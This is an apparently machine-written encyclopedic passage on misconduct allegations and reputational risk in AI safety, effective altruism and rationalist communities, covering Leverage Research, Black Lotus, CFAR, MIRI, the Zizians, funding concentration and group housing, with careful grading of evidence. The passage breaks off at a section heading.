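# Misconduct and reputational risk in AI safety communities: charisma, shared housing, concentrated funding and the safeguards proposed

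## The AI safety field, its communities and how to read the evidence

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams working to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew largely out of two small communities. One, effective altruism (EA), uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The other, the rationalist community, formed around the essays of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many people in these communities have shared houses, friends, employers and funders.

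Current and former members of these communities have accused leaders, employers and colleagues of psychological abuse, sexual harassment and misuse of money. In the best-known case, a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, once EA's most famous donor, of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Few of the other cases have reached a verdict, and the accused often give a different account.

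### How the communities overlap and where they part

Effective altruism (EA) took shape about fifteen years ago around the idea of giving money or time to major causes as effectively as possible. It has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs its main conferences and website, the EA Forum, but does not direct the movement. EA now emphasizes reducing the dangers of AI more than any other cause, as CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, acknowledged in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson added that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for years received much more of the money.

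Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, are about how to think more rationally, and he was among the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), describes two virtues rationalists prize: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual or rule-breaking routes. Brennan, a rationalist, credits these habits with the community's early warnings about AI but considers them dangerous in combination.

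*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how these communities and others came together through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) thereby left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One strength that matters a good deal for misconduct is that a university usually has a personnel office and a complaints procedure, both of which a new nonprofit has to build.

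The overlap between AI safety researchers and effective altruists is easy to overstate. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30 and 84% were male, while most of the effective altruists were over 30 and 60% were male. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although they predicted that their own community would say the opposite. The survey probably exaggerates the gap in priorities because it excluded technical alignment researchers from the effective altruist sample. It also recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it missed people who read neither site.

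Many people working on AI safety have little or no connection to effective altruism (EA) or the rationalist community. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a retreat where nearly all the sessions were on AI and where a talk about earning money in order to give it away, once a staple of the movement, left a cold audience politely puzzled. Others in the field are academics, civil servants and company engineers who have never been to an EA event or a rationalist party. Two US government agencies, for example, fund university research on AI control and interpretability through a programme called AI Forge. Other research communities work on harms that AI systems already cause, and often do not call their work AI safety. Readers can infer very little about any of these groups from evidence about a Bay Area group house.

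### Organisations, people and money

Much of the field argues, recruits and airs its complaints on forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference centre called Lighthaven. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences, and its Community Health team takes reports of harmful behaviour. Training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact bring in newcomers, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice.

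Most of the research groups outside companies and governments are small nonprofits or university teams, but a few have become large. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several funders had together committed more than $30 million in 2025. The biggest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Some governments have AI safety institutes, which hired many people with a background in the nonprofits.

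Estimates of how many people work in the field are guesswork. By one estimate from September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 400 across both groups in 2022. The estimate covers organisations that are visibly about AI safety, and it missed many Chinese groups. People at one listed centre said it missed nearly half of their technical staff, while people at another said only about a quarter of their 25 listed colleagues fitted the description. The number must be higher by now, since some organisations have expanded very fast (BlueDot went from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026). The field is still small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March, Olson (2026) reckoned that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

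Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the field's staff. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that itself makes grants, lists thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

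The second total is a rough estimate. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds, and another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder on the list gives to another. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which would raise the total. Overall, philanthropic funding seems to have been above half a billion dollars in 2025 and has probably at least doubled since.

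### Conditions that recur in the cases

Certain features of the field recur in accounts of misconduct. None of them is wrongdoing in itself, and most organisations that have them have never faced a public accusation.

AI safety organisations are tiny and their staff are young. More than half of the technical groups in the 2025 estimate had five or fewer people on safety work. In a group that size, the founder is often also the line manager and handles personnel matters, including any complaint about the founder. Experienced heads of operations, who might set up a better arrangement, are among the hardest people for the field to hire, as are senior researchers who can supervise others. A newcomer may therefore work for someone only a few years older who has never managed anyone.

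Many people in the field see their work as urgent because they expect AI to match or surpass human abilities within years and think that human extinction could follow. These beliefs give them reason to work long hours, put up with a difficult colleague who seems brilliant, and worry that a scandal will damage the cause. Brennan found that such beliefs can make it hard to care about anything else. The same belief in a mission has helped other people. Mike Blume, one of Brennan's interviewees, arrived at an early rationalist household depressed and unemployed and left with a programming job.

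Social and professional circles in AI safety overlap more than they do in most industries. Some colleagues live together in group houses, which unrelated adults from the same community share. The institutions overlap too. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, launched a grantmaking platform called Lightcone Commons in July 2026. He and Yudkowsky are two of its fifteen evaluators. Manifund reports that the platform expected about $45 million in grants from its first round. The people advising on a researcher's next grant may therefore also run the forum where the researcher publishes, or have written the essays that drew the researcher to the field.

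Much of what the AI safety field knows is passed on by word of mouth. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts because so many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces. Warnings about people spread in much the same way. 80,000 Hours gives would-be grantmakers a practice case that combines several real ones. An applicant's last project fell apart because the applicant screamed at subordinates, but the applicant has since had anger management training and seems to get on with the current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count this history against the new proposal. A few people make such decisions in private, and the next employee may never hear about what happened.

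Finally, the field has few employers and funders. This makes a person's exit option important, meaning the savings, other work and outside friends they can fall back on after leaving a job, house or group. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

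Junior people in AI safety often have poor exit options. By one estimate, technical research fellowships alone would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025, so a junior researcher who leaves is easy to replace. Those who depend on grants have another reason to keep quiet about misconduct. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants flatter grantmakers and go to great lengths to follow even their passing suggestions. They are probably at least as cautious about making complaints.

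### Misconduct, grift and reputational risk

Misconduct here means behaviour that breaks the law, an organisation's rules or the ordinary duties people owe to those they employ, house, fund or advise. It includes harassment, assault, retaliation against people who complain, fraud and the misuse of donated money. Bad management and strange beliefs do not count as misconduct in themselves, though both appear in the cases.

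Grift is a narrower term for taking money or status by professing a mission one does not sincerely pursue. It does not cover a researcher who wins a grant, works hard and produces nothing useful, and most funders in the field expect many of their grants to fail. Because a grifter is someone who never meant to do the work, outsiders can rarely prove grift from results alone.

Reputational risk is the chance that people's beliefs about an organisation or a field will make it lose trust, staff, money or influence. These beliefs can be false, or they can be true of one person but applied to thousands of others who never met that person, as happened to effective altruists after FTX.

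Harm to people and harm to the field's reputation need to be assessed separately because they do not always occur together. An assault that only four people know about does great harm to the victim but none to anyone's reputation. A false accusation that spreads widely damages both the accused and the field. An organisation that wants to protect its reputation also has a motive to keep a complaint quiet, which leaves the person who complained worse off and may expose others to the same behaviour. A leader who calls an incident "damaging" may mean either kind of harm.

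### Grades of evidence

Nearly every case involves living people, and many of them dispute what others say about them. The evidence comes in six grades.

- An anonymous allegation comes from someone whose name readers do not know. A journalist or a complaints team may know the name and may have checked parts of the story, which makes it a good deal stronger than a post from an unknown account. Readers still cannot weigh the accuser's motives, and the accused may be unable to answer in detail.
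- In a named allegation the accuser stands behind the claim in public and risks retaliation or a libel suit. Lawsuits and criminal charges also belong here until a court rules on them, however official the paperwork looks.
- An admission is the accused person's own acceptance of some of the facts. It is often partial. Someone may admit to a relationship with an employee and deny any pressure, and an apology for causing pain may concede nothing about what took place.
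- An external investigation is an inquiry by outsiders, often a law firm, who interview witnesses and report what they find. Its weight depends on who paid, what questions the investigators had to answer, which witnesses would talk to them and how much of the report the organisation published.
- A settlement ends a dispute on agreed terms, usually for money and without any admission. People settle weak claims to save legal fees and strong ones to avoid a trial, so a settlement alone says little about who was right.
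- A court judgment is the strongest grade. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt; in a civil case an American or English court generally asks only whether the claim is more likely true than not. Either way, the judgment covers the charges that came before the court and nothing else.

These grades measure how far other people have tested a claim. A true account can keep the lowest grade permanently because the person who gave it could not afford a lawyer or feared never working in the field again.

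It also matters who wrote the evidence. Much of it comes from insiders, since outsiders seldom get access. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with troubled or intense groups, most of them unnamed in the article, and disclosed that they included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties helped people speak frankly, but they also mean that Brennan was not a neutral party. Writing about money raises the same issue. The 80,000 Hours guide opens by disclosing that its author once worked for Coefficient Giving and that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

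### The missing base rate

No one has established how common misconduct is in AI safety compared with similar fields. A reliable comparison would need a count of incidents under a fixed definition and a count of the people at risk, both for AI safety and for groups such as technology start-ups, university laboratories or other young charities.

All of these are missing. Incidents come to light only when someone reports them, and people's willingness to report varies with how safe they feel and how much they trust whoever takes the complaint. The number of people exposed depends on where one draws the boundary of the community. Ten incidents among the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate would be a rate of about 0.9%. Including the many thousands of effective altruists and rationalists who attend the same parties and conferences would make the rate far lower. But several of the best-known accusations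 concern people who never held a job in AI safety, so the choice of boundary also changes how many incidents are counted.

Publicity also distorts the picture. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". On this view, abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but people talk more about cases that involve an unusual philosophy. These communities also argue about themselves at length on public forums, which leaves a written record that a restaurant chain, for example, would not. But complaints that stay with an employer, a funder or a circle of friends leave no public record, and the number of such complaints is unknown.

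## Charismatic leaders and high-demand groups

A high-demand group claims so much of its members' time, beliefs and relationships that leaving is hard. Many people would call such a group a "cult", but that word tends to start arguments over its definition. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community's history, and names three. Leverage Research was a nonprofit that tried to build a complete theory of human psychology. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. The Zizians are a loose circle of vegan anarchists whom the authorities link to six violent deaths. Some of the unnamed groups seem to have produced nothing worse than bad opinions.

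### How a group comes to control its members

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: tradition, legal rules and charisma. Followers credit a charismatic leader with "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers", though Weber's definition does not require the leader to have them. He thought of charisma more as a relationship than as a trait, one that lasts only while followers recognise it. Charismatic authority also has no built-in limits, unlike a manager's, which is limited by the job description. Eileen Barker, a sociologist of religion, warned that followers may let a charismatic leader pronounce on every part of their lives. They may also come to depend on the movement for money, friends and spiritual guidance.

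The people Brennan interviewed described how rationalists can be drawn into such a relationship even though they came together to think more clearly. The steps below combine their accounts, and not every group went through all of them.

Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences, imply that learning to think better will make a reader successful, happy and one of the few who shape humanity's future. Several interviewees called this promise raw material for a cult. Some newcomers want a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a part in a grand plan, and they are disappointed to find ordinary people muddling through. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay for a bed in the Bay Area. Transgender people were particularly likely to join because their families had often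 cut them off and the groups accepted them.

Newcomers also learn to distrust ordinary authorities. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists see society doing very bad things, such as developing self-improving AI, and conclude they should work things out for themselves. Sometimes they are right to, as when rationalists took COVID-19 seriously while many others were still dismissing it. But people who give up on expert opinion lose one way of catching their own mistakes, and Taylor thought some people are not smart enough to reach good conclusions alone.

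People who believe that society is wrong, but doubt that they can do better, may look for someone wiser to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities." This deference is common and usually does little damage. Many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, which in Brennan's view leads to poorly thought-out opinions about charities.

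Yudkowsky is the thinker rationalists might most naturally defer to. One former admirer complained on the EA Forum that many people, including the writer, had spent their formative years under the influence of his views on a wide range of subjects. That influence is a reason to worry about thousands of people sharing the same errors, but it is not evidence of control. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building since the first rationalist group house, spends time with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation.

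Deference becomes more dangerous when a group scrutinizes its own members. Asked about daily life, one person in or close to a troubled group recalled "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. Brennan argues that five hours of emotional processing can make any conflict feel profound and unsolvable. Whoever leads the conversation also learns what each person is ashamed of. Members feel guilty when they fall short and grow suspicious of outsiders who do not join in.

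Isolation removes the remaining check on a group's ideas. People normally test whether an idea is reasonable by seeing how others react to it, but a member who talks only to four housemates who already believe it hears only agreement. By this stage the group may also supply the member's job, housing, friends and partner. This weakens the member's exit option (what they have to fall back on after leaving), so even someone who has begun to doubt may stay.

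### Leverage Research

Leverage, led by Geoff Anders, began in 2011 and aimed to make the world much better by the most effective means available. Its members shared houses that doubled as offices, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland, California. They worked on many projects, but outsiders knew them best for trying to make people more capable by understanding how minds work.

This work centred on Connection Theory, which was meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Brennan describes the two main techniques. In "charting", people drew a diagram of the connections in someone's mind to find and fix whatever was causing trouble. In "belief reporting", a person formed a firm intention to tell the truth, then stated what they "really" believed. Trainers used such methods in sessions that could last six hours or more, called "debugging" after the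 programming term.

These techniques caused trouble partly because people acted on the results. Someone who belief-reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, although the report reflected only a passing irritation. Researchers also noticed that Connection Theory did not explain everything, and they began to explore bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Over time many became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about demons and magic. Factions carried on existing quarrels through occult rituals. The core project broke up in 2019.

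Much of the isolation at Leverage came from convenience. Living together saved money, and the organisation provided meals and transport, handled people's mail, and looked after those who had mental health crises during debugging. Some researchers therefore got work, therapy, friendship, romance and housing from one source, and found themselves helpless when they left. Research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier teams could not see what was happening in the worse ones. Leverage also disliked firing people and instead moved them from team to team, including some who were hurting others and some whom Connection Theory was hurting. Outsiders unintentionally added to the isolation, because members who went to rationalist parties had to justify or apologise for their employer and so went to fewer of them.

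Few people outside the Bay Area knew much of this until 2021. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post from that year, set out basic facts about the organisation because Anders and a successor, "Leverage 2.0", were seeking money in a new field. Then on 13 October Zoe Curzi, a former member, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium. Curzi alleged, among other things, that Leverage had gone to great lengths to control what people said about it. In a LessWrong thread on the earlier post, a reader disliked the reported claim that Anders had everyone who left sign an unofficial agreement not to talk badly about the organisation. The reader wanted to see the wording, and would be less troubled if the agreement also forbade praise or allowed criticism in general terms.

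*Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, an unsigned document that appears to be Curzi's supplement, describes the time after its author left Leverage in 2019. Hearing the group's jargon, or the names of its leaders or of places in Oakland, set off a fight-or-flight response in which the author's thoughts froze. The author woke in tears or with a throat closed in panic, and a partner had to sleep elsewhere. The account is strong evidence that the author suffered but weaker evidence of the cause, because other people who left Leverage at about the same time remember it differently.

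Anders replied partly by disputing the conditions under which people were speaking. *Incentives and helping people to speak up*, a set of notes giving Anders's side, concedes that it "obviously looks like I don't want info to come out". It argues that some former members were afraid of the rationalists, especially Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who had offered a bounty to encourage people to come forward. Anders wanted as many true stories as possible to emerge without undue pressure on anyone. Ten days after Curzi's post, Anders also spoke with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clearer thinking. A transcript came out in November. In December, Leverage's former head of operations published a long personal account, *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*.

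Leverage also opened its own inquiry, but no outside investigator has established which accounts are right. The evidence remains testimony, nearly all of it from people with ties to one side. Lydia Laurenson, a journalist who wrote a history of the organisation, disclosed in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that one of the sources was a close friend. A critic on the EA Forum, discussing *The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, complained that Laurenson had left out serious matters, alleging that Leverage had placed spies in other organisations and tried to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that several members had suffered what looked like psychotic breaks. The critic said Laurenson made it sound as if Leverage had fallen apart through contact with ancient magic and through no fault of its members, and called this a fun story that did not match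 what had happened.

Insiders also tended to think Leverage was worse than its neighbours. A commenter in the discussion of *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* scored organisations by how far they distorted people's sense of reality, giving Leverage about 9 and no other organisation more than 7. Another guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified by watching a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by watching a random CFAR employee. Both figures are personal impressions, but they suggest that the harm was concentrated in particular teams and years, which fits Brennan's finding that some research groups stayed more or less normal to the end.

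### Black Lotus and CFAR's handling of complaints

Brent Dill was the obvious leader of Black Lotus. Its members shared several frameworks that were supposed to help them cut through social norms and take charge of their lives, including one taken from the role-playing game *Mage: the Ascension*. They thought Dill understood the frameworks best, which gave him a good deal of control over the members.

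Brennan's interviewees described several ways Dill used it. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and he would dissect any outsider's choice to expose the hidden motive. One interviewee considered this worse than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone afterwards. If a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would consult several others. If three of them sided with the objector, he would send the fourth to change the objector's mind. Dill also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Someone who believed this and judged actions only by their consequences could see almost any sacrifice of time, money or sex as worthwhile.

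In September 2018, three posts on Medium accused Dill of abuse. In March 2019, CFAR published an account of its own mistakes in which it called the allegations credible and said it believed Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners". This was CFAR's judgment of the allegations, not a court verdict.

CFAR had been warned months earlier, in January 2018, when a former partner of Dill's took allegations to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel, made up of one CFAR staff member and two outside volunteers, recommended against a ban in April, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons, so the leaders did not know that anyone had alleged abuse. CFAR admitted that its leaders should still have noticed something was wrong, because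 the report read like a press release and repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word. Dill attended at least two more CFAR parties after the complaint.

The panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, who might help an investigator find a pattern. CFAR had not made sure that the panel's members studied how to investigate abuse. Some of CFAR's own staff were Dill's friends, and he had told several staff members that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they took for an unwelcome offer of help. Staff often found his behaviour manipulative and kept him away from some events, but they decided case by case and never searched online for his past writings, which might have shown that other communities had already thrown him out.

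A year before the public allegations, CFAR let Dill help at a summer programme for high school students. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and a CFAR employee asked the camp director to allow it. The student had already decided not to go by the time other staff stopped the plan, and later reported no harm. CFAR did not invite Dill to any more youth programmes, but it did not ban him from its other events and later considered that a mistake. The employee who had asked the director to allow the invitation left in November 2018.

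CFAR said it knew of no serious harm from its dealings with Dill, but many people told CFAR that they had met him at one of its events or trusted him more because he was there. It disbanded the panel and made it easier for staff to veto invitations. Critics credited its eventual candour but objected to the six-month wait, because CFAR had known in September about his friendships with staff and his work at the youth camp. The admission is good evidence about CFAR, because CFAR had reason to make itself look better, but it is weaker evidence about Dill, because CFAR also had reason to distance itself from him.

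*Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026), a pseudonymous FAQ defending Dill, maintains that almost all the claims against him are false and that his private account has stayed the same for years. It suggests that a journalist or lawyer should look into the matter. The FAQ does not set out Dill's account or answer the former partners' allegations in any detail, and it relies heavily on the writer's good experience of working with him.

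### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's post led others to speak. Jessica Taylor had been a researcher from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of AI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor wrote of having said little in public until then, largely out of fear. The post was partly a response to a commentator who had claimed that established rationalist communities have excellent norms that prevent what happened at Leverage, a claim Taylor's experience suggested was wrong.

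Former colleagues mostly accepted Taylor's sincerity and rejected the comparison with Leverage. One who had overlapped with Taylor at MIRI for more than two years saw a large difference between MIRI and Leverage, but agreed that it was a good time to re-examine how safe the community's organisations were. Another, writing as Taylor's former employer, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting events as remembered, and worried that an employer's criticism would discourage others from speaking. Someone else pointed out that CFAR and MIRI did not make staff sign agreements to keep quiet, and that CFAR employees criticised the organisation more often than they praised it.

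A commenter who appeared to have worked at CFAR made a separate set of claims, which drew stronger objections. The commenter wrote that at least four people who had worked in some capacity with the CFAR and MIRI team had had psychotic episodes. One respondent did not know who this could refer to and called several of the commenter's points "flatly false". Another said that a passage about staff cutting themselves off from society did not match their own time at CFAR at all, and that their outside friendships had grown stronger there.

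The argument then turned to the cause of Taylor's mental health problems. Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger, attributed them to the influence of one named individual and said that Taylor had left this out. Readers seem to have found this persuasive. According to Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, the original post's score on LessWrong fell from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment reached 382. The votes don't show which explanation is right, and the two are compatible, since a frightening job can leave someone more open to a bad influence. Anyone at MIRI with a similar story would have seen how quickly readers shifted their attention from the employer to the accuser's state of mind.

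### The Zizians

The Zizians take their name from Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area to join the effective altruists and rationalists. The people given this name do not use it, and do not consider themselves a group or LaSota their leader. Six deaths have been linked to the group, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Two of the dead were associates of the group, both killed in violent confrontations.

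In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, survived a stabbing that he said several people had carried out, and shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two others with murder, on the theory that their attack had provoked the fatal shot. Someone stabbed Lind to death in January 2025, before he could testify, and prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder. The trial of the two people charged over the 2022 shooting is due to begin in January 2027.

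Three days after Lind's death, a border patrol agent and an associate of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. Teresa Youngblut, who survived it, has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reported in July that Youngblut's lawyers had waited 18 months for prosecutors to share their evidence and had received little.

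In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, who died at home at the end of 2022 (VTDigger, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, 2026). The district attorney said Zajko had not acted alone, according to The Banner. Zajko had already denied the killings in a statement published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), writing that "my friends and I aren't a murder cult".

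LaSota faces a federal charge in Maryland of possessing firearms while a fugitive. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison and does not allege that she killed anyone. She has pleaded not guilty, and the Maryland U.S. Attorney's Office notes that an indictment is merely an allegation. In March 2026 the judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that by November she was to represent herself.

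Rationalists had broken with the group before any of these deaths. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events after staff raised concerns about her. LaSota and others accused CFAR and MIRI of misusing donations, discriminating against trans women and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019, police arrested four of them at a protest outside a CFAR retreat. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and gave it its name. Yudkowsky later refused to read a statement Snyder had addressed to him, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime". The group's ideas came partly from rationalist writing, but its members acted against the community's institutions and without their support.

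### Groups with outside goals

Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when their work put them in contact with the outside world. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, set out to recruit talented young rationalists. It was demanding, and its members believed they were doing something very important. But when asked what they did all day, former residents talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job, helping someone immigrate, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

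The same difference appeared inside Leverage. The team that helped start a cryptocurrency called Reserve was among the more functional, while members thought the teams devoted to long debugging sessions were "cultier". CFAR fits this pattern even though its subject is how people think, because it mostly tried out new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

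Brennan's explanation is that people working toward an outside goal can find out when they are wrong. A programmer can see whether a program runs, but someone with a theory about a housemate's hidden motives can explain away any evidence against it. Ordinary work is also boring, which makes it harder to feel like one of the most important people who ever lived. According to the interviews, people at Leverage and among the Zizians did feel that way.

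The finding rests on what people remembered in ten interviews, and the cause could run the other way. Stable people may prefer projects with results, while people in distress are drawn to long conversations about their minds. Two cases also fit the finding poorly. Black Lotus built a large camp every year, and one member who had been stuck for years in a dead-end job discovered that he was good at managing when he ran a dozen people on the construction team. This outside goal helped him a lot but did not prevent the alleged abuse. LaSota's circle also had a very practical project in its early days, when it bought an old tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to California. Outside goals probably help keep a group's beliefs realistic, but they offer less protection against a leader who mistreats people.

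Brennan advises individuals to have friends outside the community, keep work, housing and therapy separate, and be wary of a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. Brennan also advises friends of someone in a troubled group to stay in touch and avoid forcing that person to defend it.

### Whether beliefs or coercion did the damage

Many academics who study abusive groups think the control comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation and manipulation, and that the beliefs are only an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs were the core of the problem.

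The Zizians are Brennan's main example. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, addresses how to choose when others may be able to predict the choice. Its answer to blackmail, never paying, is attractive because blackmailers who can foresee the refusal gain nothing by making the threat. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened, and had argued for this seriously for years before any violence. The reasoning works only if the other side can predict the policy and would back down because of it, so escalating against a stranger who knows nothing of the policy leads to a fight.

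Snyder's case bears on the question as well. Before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which would leave no opportunity for coercion. But a court has yet to decide whether he killed anyone, let alone why. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, since members cut themselves off from friends and there are no former members to ask. (One person arrested at the 2019 protest has since told *Rolling Stone* of breaking off contact in 2022.)

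The interviewees' accounts of themselves are better evidence, but people who were manipulated may sincerely report that they acted on their beliefs, because successful manipulation feels like conviction. Manipulation and belief are hard to separate in the case of Black Lotus, where Dill taught that everyone is selfish. Followers who believed this had a reason to distrust anyone who might have warned them about him.

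Thousands of rationalists believe that AI may soon cause human extinction, but very few of them have joined an abusive group. Mike Blume believed in the cause and left Benton House better off. So that belief alone cannot be enough to cause the harm. The beliefs most closely tied to the harm were narrower ones, about demons, hidden motives and how to answer threats, and they seem to have flourished where members heard little disagreement. Both sides of the dispute are probably describing the same process, in which isolation protected bad ideas from criticism and those ideas gave members reasons to isolate themselves further.

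### Whether a group needs a leader

Black Lotus fits the popular picture of a cult with one person at the centre. One interviewee told Brennan that he still treasures the beautiful experiences he had at the camp when Dill was away. By contrast, interviewees who knew Leverage were clear that it had no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst teams everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake that night with panic attacks from being debugged themselves.

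If that is right, removing a bad leader will not always be enough. People who share a theory that justifies constantly probing each other's minds can do one another serious harm, and the theory can take the place that Weber gave to the leader. But the lack of a single wrongdoer does not clear the people in charge. Someone at Leverage had to decide, or at least accept, that teams would keep secrets from each other and that people who hurt others would move to a new team instead of leaving. If Anders did ask leavers not to speak badly of the organisation, as alleged, that too was a leader's decision. Ordinary management could have changed all of these practices without first finding one person to blame.

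### Whether half a dozen groups is many

If the rationalist community has had about 10,000 members, the three groups that Brennan names alone amount to about one for every 3,300 people. At that rate, the United States would have about 100,000 such groups, which seems like a lot.

The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, a wider boundary would lower the rate, and three groups are too few to give a reliable one. Brennan's larger count of half a dozen includes some groups that did no apparent harm. The United States as a whole is not a good comparison, because rationalists are disproportionately young people who moved to an expensive city and share houses with people they met through a common interest. The Bay Area has a long history of groups that became absorbed in psychology and their own dynamics, from the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre, to Circling, a practice in which people talk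 at length about how they are experiencing each other. A fair test would compare rationalists with those groups, and with start-ups and small churches that recruit people of the same age, but nobody has counted how many of those are abusive.

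## Group houses and living with an employer

People usually live in group houses because it is cheaper and friendlier than living alone, and most of these houses have no charismatic leader or theory about their residents' minds. The arrangement becomes riskier when a housemate is also the boss. The best-documented case is Nonlinear, a small nonprofit whose founders lived and travelled with two of their staff in 2022.

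### Why people share houses

Money is the simplest reason people live in group houses. AI safety work clusters in places such as Berkeley, San Francisco, London and Oxford, where rents are high, while many junior people live on stipends or short grants. A landlord may not want a tenant whose income stops in four months, but housemates who know the field are more likely to understand.

Newcomers also tend to arrive without local ties. Someone who moves abroad for a research fellowship may know nobody outside the office. A group house offers company and introductions that can lead to the next job. The residents also share a mission, which matters to people whose old friends find it strange to worry about AI.

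These benefits are real, as the former residents of Benton House found. Some houses exist mainly to provide them, such as the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gives people room and board while they work on projects that might not pay enough to cover their housing.

In a house of equals, residents give up little independence because no one person controls both their housing and their job. They can quit a job without losing their room, or fall out with a housemate without losing their job. Things can still go badly wrong, for example when one resident accuses another of sexual harassment and both still live there.

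### How dependence builds

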